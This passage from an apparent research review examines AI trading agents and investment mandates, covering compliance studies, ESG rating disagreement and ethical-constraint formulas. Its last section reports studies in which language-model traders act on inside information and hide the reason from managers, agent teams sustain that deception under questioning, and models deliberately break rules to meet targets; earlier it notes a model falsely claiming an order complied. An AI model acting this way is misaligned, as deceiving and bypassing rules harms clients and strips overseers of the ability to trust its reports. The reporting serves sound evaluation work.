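3. Convert each distance into a score on a smooth curve. A portfolio at least two percentage points inside a limit scores 1, one exactly on the limit scores 0.68, and one five points outside scores 0.10.
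4. Multiply the scores for all the rules.
5. Repeat for eight variations and average the results.

Because the curve is smooth, the algorithm can calculate which way to shift the weights to improve compliance. An agent with a penalty in its reward has to learn this by trial and error.

The researchers trained the agents on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them from January 2021 to May 2026, with no program correcting their trades. The trained agents' results are averages over five training runs.

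| Strategy | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained agent | 96.2% | 115.7% | 0.76 | 32.2% |
| Unconstrained agent that sees the market label | 97.9% | 92.2% | 0.69 | 29.4% |
| Agent with a penalty in its reward | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 | 22.9% |
| Neurosymbolic agent | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 | 25.4% |
| Equal weights, never adjusted to the limits | 7.2% | 69.5% | 0.88 | 20.2% |
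| Equal weights, projected into the limits | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 | 21.1% |

The neurosymbolic agent complied far more often than the other trained agents, and its breaches were smaller. A typical breach was 4.6 percentage points beyond a limit, compared with about 20 points for the unconstrained agents. But it still breached a limit on 4.8% of days, or about twelve trading days a year. Yıldız and colleagues hold that good returns can't offset a breach, and they conclude that an agent in real use would still need a hard constraint. With their method, that constraint would have less to correct.

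Equal weights are 50% stocks, 30% bonds and 20% commodities, which satisfies both the bull and the bear limits. An investor who held that mix throughout, without looking at the mandate, would have breached it only on the 97 crisis days. The neurosymbolic agent's overall compliance rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher, though it complied on about three-quarters of the crisis days. The simple program that moved equal weights into the current limits never breached the mandate and had a better Sharpe ratio than any of the agents trained to comply.

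This also helps explain the lower return. Stocks did well in the test period and the mandate restricted them, so any compliant portfolio would probably have earned less than the unconstrained agents. But the projected equal weights were subject to the same limits and earned 58.1%, so the mandate doesn't explain the further drop to 39.8%, a difference of about $18,000 on a $100,000 investment.

Yıldız and colleagues explain that their agent never learned to prefer one stock fund or bond fund over another because random exploration obscured the weak signal from daily returns. Conventional optimisation did no better. The mix with the best Sharpe ratio in the training data within each set of limits earned 31.0% in the test, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.51.

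The researchers attribute the gap between their method and the penalty to what the agents learn, since a penalty makes a breach acceptable whenever the extra return covers the penalty. This explanation is only partly convincing, because λ in their own loss also weighs compliance against return. They tested only one penalty strength but six values of λ, across which breaches ranged from 4.8% to 22.9% of days. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't test an agent with a Lagrange multiplier, and they set trading costs to zero.

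Compliance in this experiment also depends on how the model labels the market. If it labels the market a crisis, a portfolio with 50% in stocks is in breach, whatever the trustees think. Breaches were most common just after the label changed. A version of the agent with a slightly lower λ breached its limits on 22.3% of days in the first three days of bull markets, compared with 7.5% of later bull-market days. An institution that wants limits like these would have to agree on who declares a crisis and how quickly the manager must respond.

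In an earlier version of the mandate, the limits for the three kinds of market overlapped, and the agent settled on nearly the same portfolio for all three. When the researchers gradually increased the overlap, breaches fell from 4.8% of days to none, but the agent almost stopped adjusting to the market. Trustees who had written separate crisis limits to get protection in a crisis would not have got it, and a count of breaches would not have revealed the problem. Trustees can test for this before training by checking whether one portfolio would satisfy every set of limits.

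### From free text to typed limits

A language model can read the policy statement itself, but it may treat the limits as suggestions. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, therefore separate reading a mandate from enforcing it. Their test system gives language models $1 million to invest in companies from the S&P 500. A mandate first becomes a set of typed limits, meaning named fields with numbers that a program can check. There are three presets:

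| Preset | Most in one company | Most companies | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | No requirement |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | No requirement |

If the client uses freer wording, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model fills in the same fields and gives a confidence level. When confidence is low or the text is contradictory, the system flags the mandate and uses the balanced limits. One model then proposes a portfolio, and an ordinary program called the critic cuts back any position that exceeds a limit.

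These fields leave out most of what a cautious retiree cares about. They restrict concentration, but a conservative portfolio can still have 90% of its money in stocks, whereas the stock-share formula would give a client with a γ of 6 only 26%. If stocks fell by 40%, a retiree with 90% in stocks would lose 36%, even if the limits were perfectly enforced. The default is also questionable, because a client whose instructions the model can't interpret gets looser limits than one who clearly asks for caution. Buchak's argument for adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude supports giving both clients the tighter limits.

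Cai and colleagues tested enforcement with 90 portfolios that five models built under the balanced mandate. None held more than 10% in one company or more than 20 companies, but in 24 the largest holding was exactly 10%. A 10% holding breaches the limit as soon as it rises faster than the rest of the portfolio, so a careful manager would keep it below 10%.

The critic still had to intervene in 37 of the 90 portfolios, because some holdings were too large to trade easily. The models weren't given this liquidity limit, so they couldn't follow it. These results come from a preset mandate on one date and don't show how accurately a model translates free text into rules.

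According to Cai and colleagues, *PortBench*, a 2026 benchmark in which language models choose portfolios from six asset classes, also gives models written investor profiles. It scores each finished portfolio against the profile but doesn't require a match. The models failed to beat an equally weighted portfolio in 90% of model-profile combinations. Cai and colleagues' own models beat equal weights only when they had good analysis to work from. Like the neurosymbolic study, these results suggest that an institution should compare any agent with a simple compliant portfolio before paying for the agent.

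### Obeying a rule and explaining it

More complicated rules are harder for language models to follow. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and American stocks with simulated money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Every four hours, each model could gather information and place orders. It had to put the system's hard limits first (such as a maximum order of 20% of the account), then the client's hard limits, then the client's preferences. It also had to list the rules it checked and explain how it resolved any conflicts.

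A program checked whether the models obeyed the hard rules, and another language model scored their explanations from 0 to 1.

| Model | Decision rounds that passed every hard rule | Explanation score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 0.88 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 0.62 | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | 0.78 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 0.68 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | 0.51 | 4.4% |

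DeepSeek complied almost as often as Gemini, but its explanations were much worse. Many of its compliant decisions showed little sign that it had checked the rules, and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. Such compliance may be partly luck and could disappear when the market changes. Returns didn't indicate compliance either, since DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned nearly the same amount while GPT-5.4 broke hard rules far more often.

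The most common hard breach was exceeding a 15% limit on any single asset. GPT-5.4 did this 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. Zhao and colleagues found that the models had generally miscalculated how much they would own after the trade, rather than ignored the rule. For example, if a $10,000 account already has $1,200 in bitcoin, a further $400 order is only 4% of the account but raises the holding to 16%. A few lines of code would catch this kind of error every time.

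The experiment probably overstates how often a carefully instructed agent would break rules. The prompt told the models, "Profit is your primary mission", and the preferences discouraged them from doing nothing for two rounds in a row. Some preferences were also nearly impossible to satisfy together. The client discouraged trades smaller than 10% of the account, but wanted any position change above 10% spread over several rounds. An agent building a 14% position would violate the second preference if it bought everything at once, and the first if it split the purchase. The client also wanted 30% to 70% in a group of cryptocurrencies, of which only ether and solana were named. This is barely achievable with at most 15% in each, and may have encouraged models to treat 15% as a target.

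*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated market where a program blocks any order that breaks a rule. The rules vary between settings and include daily limits on price moves, a ban on selling shares bought the same day and caps on borrowing. The program rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. None of these orders went through, and some of Kimi K3's broke no market rule but exceeded its cash or holdings.

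Astra's low figure is partly due to inactivity. It placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, and Luo and colleagues count those as having no rejections. Leaving them out would raise its average to roughly 15%, compared with about 13% for Claude Fable. A few rejections depended on facts missing from the prompt, such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. Supplying these facts didn't clearly reduce the problem, though the comparison rests on few sessions.

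In one case, an older DeepSeek model managed 900 shares in a setting modelled on the Chinese market, where trade prices must be within 10% of the previous day's close. The model wrote that the stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell all 900 shares at that price, and its output stated that the order complied with every rule.

The agents also broke the rules more often when the client had a greater appetite for risk. When the prompt described an aggressive investor, the program rejected 14.6% of Astra's orders, compared with 3.2% for a conservative one. For Kimi the figures were 28.8% and 9.0%. The two kinds of investor faced different price histories, so the description may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer can't assume that a language model will obey limits as closely when a client asks for more risk, even though the client hasn't asked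 to loosen them.

A trader's written explanation can make a model worse at checking orders. Luo and colleagues asked four models to judge 256 past orders, half of which the program had rejected. When Claude Fable saw only the rules, the order and the state of the account, it wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders. With the trader's explanation added, it approved 19. An explicit instruction to check each rule reduced this to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect, so the evidence of harm is limited to one model, but it supports letting a program decide whatever it can calculate.

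### The policy statement as the boundary

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes how a whole investment institution might use AI agents that have to work within a policy statement written by people. The design's 44 agents forecast returns, propose portfolios by 21 methods, criticise each other's proposals and vote. One agent acts as chief risk officer and checks every proposal against the policy statement. Another acts as chief investment officer, combines the proposals into one portfolio and writes a memo for a human committee. All three researchers co-founded Altbridge, a firm in this business, so they have an interest in the idea's success.

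Their example statement mixes hard constraints with soft targets, which the agents may miss if they explain why in the memo. In a trial run in March 2026, the agents missed two of the targets:

| Clause | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only 18 listed asset classes | Hard | Met |
| Tracking error of at most 6% | Hard | 2.4% |
| Return of inflation plus 3–4% | Soft | 6.9% expected, before inflation |
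| Volatility of 8–12% | Soft | 7.5% expected |
| Maximum drawdown of 25% | Soft | 25.6% in a simulation of 1996–2026 |

A program that strictly enforced both targets would have had to add risk because volatility was too low, even though the drawdown was already too large. Scaling the same mix up to 8% volatility would have increased the drawdown to about 27%. A different mix might have met both targets, but the example shows why an institution may prefer an explanation to automatic correction. Ang and colleagues believe asking for an explanation is also closer to how investment committees use a policy statement.

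This conflicts with the view of Yıldız and colleagues that a breach counts whatever its cause. Which view is right probably depends on the clause. An agent controls what it buys, so a ban on tobacco or derivatives can be absolute. But it doesn't control prices, so no program can guarantee a maximum drawdown, and a 10% limit needs some provision for holdings that grow past it. The danger is in not stating whether a limit is absolute. The example statement calls the 25% figure a "limit", and a trustee who read only that word might not realise that the agents can exceed it.

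Even a hard limit depends on how risk is measured. The 6% tracking-error limit applies to a forecast, and one of the agents produces the risk estimates behind that forecast. Another agent in the design rewrites the other agents' instructions and code after comparing their forecasts with what happened. It can't edit the policy statement or the compliance instructions, and a person must approve its larger changes. But if it changed the risk estimates so that the same holdings had half the forecast tracking error, the portfolio could stray twice as far from the benchmark under the same 6% limit. The institution should therefore protect the way risk is estimated as well as the limit itself.

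The committee could also become a rubber stamp. Ang and colleagues suggest making it record a response to each deviation in the memo. Since the trader's explanation misled Claude Fable when it checked orders, it would make sense to show the committee each limit and the measured figure before the agent's reasons for breaching it.

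## Stating ethical limits

People who ask to invest ethically can mean at least four things. They may refuse to own certain companies, prefer companies that behave better than their rivals, accept a lower return to support a cause, or want their money to change what companies do. A program can block every purchase of tobacco shares once someone has listed the tobacco companies, but a ban may not be what the client wants. Each of the four aims needs its own formula, and each formula captures the aim only partly.

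### Four wishes and four formulas

A refusal to own certain companies is an exclusion. If wᵢ is the fraction of the portfolio in company i, the rule is:

wᵢ = 0 for every company i on the list

An exclusion is easy to check and applies however much return it costs. But it treats every company on the list alike, so a cigarette maker that is closing its factories gets the same zero weight as one that is building more. It also gives the agent no guidance about companies that aren't on the list, so the money that leaves tobacco may go into gambling.

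A preference for better companies is a tilt:

wᵢ = bᵢ × (1 + θ × zᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the company's share of a benchmark index, zᵢ is its ethical score in standard deviations above or below the index average, and θ sets the strength of the tilt. With θ = 0.5, a company that makes up 2% of the index and scores 1 gets 3% of the portfolio. A tobacco company that makes up 1% of the index and scores −1 gets 0.5%, so a client who thinks tobacco is wrong still owns tobacco shares. They may even make up more of her portfolio than of the index, because a cigarette maker with good labour and environmental records can have an above-average score.

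A willingness to give up return for a cause becomes an extra term in the client's utility:

E[R] − (γ/2) × Var[R] + δ × Σ wᵢzᵢ

The sum is the portfolio's average ethical score, and δ is the yearly return the client would give up to raise that score by 1. If δ is 0.5%, the agent treats a company with a score of −2 as if its yearly return were one percentage point lower. A high enough expected return can therefore outweigh any ethical objection. If the agent expects the company to beat the alternatives by 1.5 points, it buys the shares, much as an agent with a fixed penalty breaches a limit when the profit is large enough.

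The extra term also makes it harder to infer risk appetite from holdings. Suppose a client with γ = 3 and δ = 1% can choose only between cash and a stock fund with a score of −1. She acts as if the fund's expected excess return were 4% instead of 5%, so she holds 41% in stocks rather than 51%. An adviser who doesn't know about her ethical objection would conclude that her γ is 3.75. If the adviser then used that figure to decide how much she should hold of a stock fund she had no objection to, she would get too little of it.

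A wish to change what companies do requires an outcome target:

E[outcome if the agent acts] − E[outcome if it does not] ≥ target

The outcome might be tonnes of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. This formula comes closest to what many campaigners want, but it is by far the hardest to use because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The portfolio's carbon footprint, meaning the client's share of emissions from the companies she invests in, is a poor substitute because it can fall without any cut in emissions. If an oil company accounts for 20 tonnes of her footprint each year and the agent sells its shares to another investor, her footprint falls by 20 tonnes, but the company pumps the same amount of oil.

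Selling could still matter if enough investors did it, since a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* and found it too small to change companies' investment decisions meaningfully. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that raising polluting companies' financing costs can even lead them to pollute more. An agent with an outcome target might therefore keep the oil shares, which an exclusion would forbid, and vote for cleaner policies. But an outcome target wouldn't satisfy a client who simply doesn't want to profit from cigarettes, even if the agent met it.

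### What investors will pay

A designer who uses the utility term needs a value for δ, and there is fairly good evidence that it is above zero for many people. In *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets studied a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a real vote on its policy. About two-thirds of participants wanted the fund to do more to promote sustainability at the companies it owned, and many of them expected this to lower returns. Members who care about sustainability were probably more likely to take part, so the share among all members could be lower.

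Putting a number on δ is harder. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023), Florian Heeb, Julian Kölbel and colleagues asked experienced private investors to choose between funds with real money at stake. The investors would pay a substantial amount for a sustainable fund, but not significantly more for one that saved ten times as much carbon dioxide. If a client would give up 0.5% a year for either fund, a designer's estimate of δ per tonne would be ten times higher using the less effective fund than using the more effective one.

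Jean-François Bonnefon, Augustin Landier and colleagues found something different in *The Moral Preferences of Investors*. They auctioned shares in companies that gave money to charity or took money from it, and participants offered roughly 70 cents more for each extra dollar a company gave per share. The different units may explain the conflict, because most people can compare one dollar with two but few know whether half a tonne of carbon dioxide is a lot. The auction stakes were also small, and someone who pays an extra dollar in an experiment may not give up $1,000 a year from her pension.

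Participants in the auctions bid about the same for a share whether or not the donation depended on their buying it. They seem to have been paying to own a company that matched their values rather than to cause the donation. Even if clients like these talk about making a difference, an exclusion or a utility term describes their preferences better than an outcome target does.

### The European duty to ask

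Since August 2022, European firms that advise clients or manage their portfolios have had to ask about sustainability preferences as part of the suitability assessment. Under the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2021/1253, a client who has such preferences can express them in three ways:

- She can set a minimum share for activities that qualify under the EU taxonomy, a legal classification of environmentally sustainable activities.
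- She can set a minimum share for "sustainable investments", a broader category in the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR).
- She can ask for investments that take account of harm to people or the environment, and choose which harms matter to her.

An agent can easily treat a minimum share as a hard constraint. But none of the three options lets a client say directly whether she objects to tobacco, or how much return she would give up. A client with strong, simple views may have to translate them into legal categories she has never heard of, and many clients will accept whatever percentage the firm suggests.

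Under ESMA's guidelines, firms should first settle the ordinary suitability questions and then look for products that fit the client's preferences. If none fit, the client can adapt her preferences, and the firm must record her decision. An agent should also store her original answer. Otherwise, a compromise she made because no product fit will look like her real preference when better-fitting products become available.

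Parliament rejected the wider retail reform in November 2026, which left this duty in place, but the categories it relies on may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new version of the SFDR that has three product categories and drops the current definition of "sustainable investment". If that becomes law, an agent that has stored "at least 20% in sustainable investments" will hold a limit based on a term the regulation no longer defines, and the firm will have to ask its clients again.

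### Raters who disagree

Tilts and utility terms need a score for every company, which most designers would buy from an agency that rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading agencies' scores for the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

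If scores follow a bell curve, two agencies whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 will put about 32% of companies in opposite halves of the ranking. The disagreement matters more to an agent that buys only the highest-scoring companies, because only about 35% of the companies in one agency's top tenth will be in the other's.

To find out why the agencies disagree, the researchers sorted all 709 of their indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They then estimated how each agency combined its categories into a final score, and divided the disagreement into three parts:

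| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both consider lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

The small share for weights is bad news for designers, because weights are the easiest part to adjust to a client's values. The agencies' measurements differ even where the facts are public. Their scores for whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that one rated well tended to do badly with the other.

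Part of the measurement problem comes from a rater effect, in which a company that scores well in one category tends to score well in the same agency's other categories. This effect explains 15% of the variation in category scores. An analyst who likes a company may be marking it generously in every category, but the way agencies organise their work could also produce the pattern.

These ratings are from 2014, but a check on 2017 data, without one of the agencies, gave very similar results. In a later summary with the same title, Berg (2025) still attributes 56% of the divergence to measurement. He expects disagreement to persist because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. A credit rating predicts default, which can later be observed, but no comparable event shows that a company was ethical.

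### An agent with its rater's values

An agent that learns from one agency's scores will pursue that agency's priorities. The three categories with the largest estimated weights were climate risk, product safety and executive pay for the agency KLD, and diversity, environmental policy and labour practices for Moody's. Two clients who both asked for "an ethical portfolio" could therefore get agents with quite different aims, without either client having chosen those aims.

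For example, only two of the six agencies measured animal welfare, and its estimated weight was zero for one of those. A client who cares mainly about animals could pay for a strong tilt towards any of the other five ratings and get nothing she wanted, even though her portfolio would have an excellent score.

Maximising a score also favours companies that the agency has overrated. If two agencies' scores have a correlation of 0.54, a company that one agency rates two standard deviations above average will, on average, be rated about 1.1 standard deviations above average by the other. The agent reports the higher score to the client because that is the score it maximised.

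Averaging several agencies' scores would cancel some of the errors, but it would also average the agencies' values, including values the client doesn't share. Another remedy is to ask the client which issues matter to her and use only the data on those. This makes her wishes clearer, but data on single issues are less reliable. The average correlation between agencies was 0.53 for environmental scores as a whole but 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, because errors in separate categories partly cancel when an agency combines them.

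Regulators could impose one standard rating method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could then manipulate. They also think the existing scores contain some real information despite the noise. An EU regulation that began to apply in July 2026 instead requires rating providers to disclose their methods but lets them choose which methods to use. An agent should probably treat disagreement between scores as a reason to ask the client. If two agencies put a company at opposite ends of the scale, the client can look at the reasons and decide.

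### Why a search for profit finds unethical strategies

Even a client with no special ethical wishes presumably doesn't want her agent to cheat. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, argue that an agent which maximises return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective takes account of the risk. The argument has five steps:

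1. The agent compares many strategies. For each strategy s it estimates an apparent return A(s), adjusted for risk.
2. Some strategies carry a hidden penalty C(s), such as a fine, compensation or a boycott if people find out. The agent doesn't know about it. The true return is T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s), where Q(s) covers ordinary forecasting errors.
3. Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if C(s) is above zero. They assume that, apart from forecasting errors, unethical strategies are as good as ethical ones after the penalty.
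4. Unethical strategies must then look better before the penalty. Their apparent returns have a higher average, and usually a wider spread because penalties vary.
5. The agent picks the strategy with the highest A(s), and so favours the group with the higher average and wider spread.

An odds ratio measures how strongly it favours them. If η is the proportion of strategies that are unethical and p is the chance that the agent picks one, the ratio is:

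Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If the ratio Υ is 1, the agent is no more likely to pick an unethical strategy than a random choice would be. Suppose 5% of strategies are unethical and Υ is 10. The odds of a random choice being unethical are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 0.53, or a probability of about 35%. Even if a regulator cut the proportion to 1%, the agent would still pick an unethical strategy about 9% of the time.

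The size of Υ depends on how often extreme returns occur. If apparent returns follow a bell curve, the best few strategies have almost the same return, so a slight advantage decides which one wins. As the number of strategies grows, p approaches 100%. If the distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common, the winner may be far ahead of the rest through luck alone, and an ethical strategy can be the lucky one. With a very large number of strategies, the ratio then settles at:

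Υ = (1 + g)^ν

Here g is the extra spread of the unethical strategies' returns, so 0.5 means 50% more, and ν describes the tail, which is fatter when ν is lower. With ν = 7, Υ is about 1.4 if g is 0.05 and about 17 if g is 0.5. When 5% of strategies are unethical, the agent's chance of picking one is about 7% in the first case and 47% in the second. A designer can't take ν from the well-known fat tail of daily share returns, because ν here describes how returns vary from one strategy to another.

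In a 2019 preprint of the paper, Beale and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were unethical. The table shows how often the best-looking strategy was unethical.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Bell curve | Fatter tails (ν = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
| Spread 20% wider | 54% | 34% |
| Both | 87% | 50% |

### How far the principle holds

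The simulation treats the 10,000 strategies as independent, but an agent's options tend to be variations on a few ideas. A strategy that buys last month's winners and one that buys the winners of the last five weeks will earn nearly the same. If the 10,000 strategies behaved like 20 independent ones, the 87% in the table would drop to about 28%. Beale and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest estimating the equivalent number of independent strategies from how often neighbouring ones have extreme returns together. A learning agent also improves the policy it has rather than sampling strategies at random, so it may never reach an unethical strategy far from its starting point, or it may start near one and settle there.

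The assumption in the third step is more doubtful. Unethical strategies could be worse than ethical ones after the penalty, since some are simply bad ideas. If they are worse by as much as the average penalty, their apparent returns are no higher on average, and they would have an advantage only if those returns were more widely spread. The principle is most convincing when a strategy's main flaw is a risk missing from the data, as with selling insurance against crashes to raise a Sharpe ratio.

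Defining "unethical" by expected penalties makes the mathematics possible, but it doesn't match what most clients mean. Under this definition, tobacco shares count as ethical unless somebody organises a boycott, because they are legal and carry no fine. A strategy that cheats people who will never find out also counts as ethical. A boycott would make an investment unethical even if the client rejected the boycotters' views and found the investment acceptable.

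Rejecting anything illegal is clearly better than subtracting the expected penalty from the reward, a remedy the definition also suggests. Suppose an illegal trade would earn $100,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so an agent that has priced it correctly will make the trade. Beale and colleagues would ideally adjust the objective for how ethical each strategy is, but they also suggest that designers may need to make the search reject unethical outcomes explicitly.

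Their most practical suggestion is to have people inspect the strategies with the highest apparent returns, since problems will be concentrated there. If Υ is 10 and 40% of the top strategies turn out to be unethical, about 6% of all strategies probably are. Inspectors should not take the 40% as the chance that the winning strategy is unethical, because that chance can be much higher. In the simulation where it was 87%, only 39% of the top 200 strategies were unethical.

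### Trading models that know the rule

The principle describes an agent that has no information about the penalty, whereas language models have learned from their training data that insider trading is illegal. In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulation. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, often traded on it, and then hid the reason from its manager.

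GPT-4 is long out of date, and the meaning of the result is in dispute. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the model was continuing a story the researchers had supplied, which doesn't show that it intended to deceive. The rate also changed substantially with the wording of the instructions. Whether the model intended to deceive will matter little to a client whose agent trades illegally, but the objection is a good reason not to treat any rate from this scenario as a forecast for real accounts.

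*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven freely available models from 2024 and early 2025. The study varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the kind of pressure, with 100 runs of each combination. A single agent made the forbidden trade in 35.4% of runs. A team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one decided, made it in 68.2%. When they made the trade, both single agents and teams concealed the reason in about 91% of cases.

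Telling the agents to behave ethically helped, but much less in a team. In about 9% of runs under the most severe pressure, an existential threat, a single agent with ethical instructions made the trade, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned. Teams with the same instructions did so in 80% of runs. This is a warning for designs in which dozens of agents manage a portfolio and criticise one another's work. However, none of the three agents had the job of checking compliance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate compliance agent would have stopped the trade.

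The best evidence on newer models comes from a broader test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave models 40 workplace tasks in which the honest result would miss a performance target. A 2026 revision tested 12 recent models and several predecessors. The table shows the share of runs in which models from four families deliberately broke an ethical, legal or safety rule.

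| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.5, then 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT (5.1, then 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro (3.0, then 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok (4.1, then 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |

Of these changes, only the increases for GPT and Grok are too large to attribute easily to chance. A broker that upgrades its model can't assume that the new version follows rules better. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 tasks, which is encouraging, but its true failure rate on tasks like these could still be almost 9%.

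Only four of the 40 tasks concern finance, so the percentages are weak evidence about trading in particular. Results on other tasks varied widely with context. In two that involved nearly the same check of experimental data, models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Language models scored the runs without human verification, though at least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of runs.

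When Li and colleagues later showed the models their own actions, GPT-5.5 judged 14 of its 17 violations unethical, and Grok 4.20 judged 46 of its 49 unethical. This suggests that most of the rule-breaking wasn't due to ignorance, but it doesn't prove that the models knew at the time, since a model may recognise a violation afterwards that it hadn't considered when it acted. These violations still differ in kind from the cryptocurrency traders' miscalculated holdings. A program can check arithmetic, but it can't detect whether an order to buy an ordinary share rests on inside information.

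Training can reduce the problem. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of team runs with the forbidden trade fell from 68% to 37%. They then used a small model trained for honesty to guide each model's answers word by word. With this addition, teams made the trade and kept up the deception in 15% of runs, compared with 62% before any training. That is a large improvement, but no compliance department would accept 15%. The researchers checked that the models could still do mathematics and answer general questions, but not whether their risk appetite had changed. Ouyang and colleagues found that ethical training can make a model more cautious with money, so a firm should measure its agent's risk appetite again after such training.

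Investment firms use a restricted list to avoid trading on inside information. When someone at the firm learns of a secret merger, the compliance department bars the firm from trading in the companies involved, whatever reason a trader gives. An agent's designer can apply the same rule, which a program can enforce without judging why the agent wants to trade. The list works only if compliance learns of the inside information before the agent acts on it, so an agent that can read a client's email or company files needs a check on what it reads as well as on what it trades.
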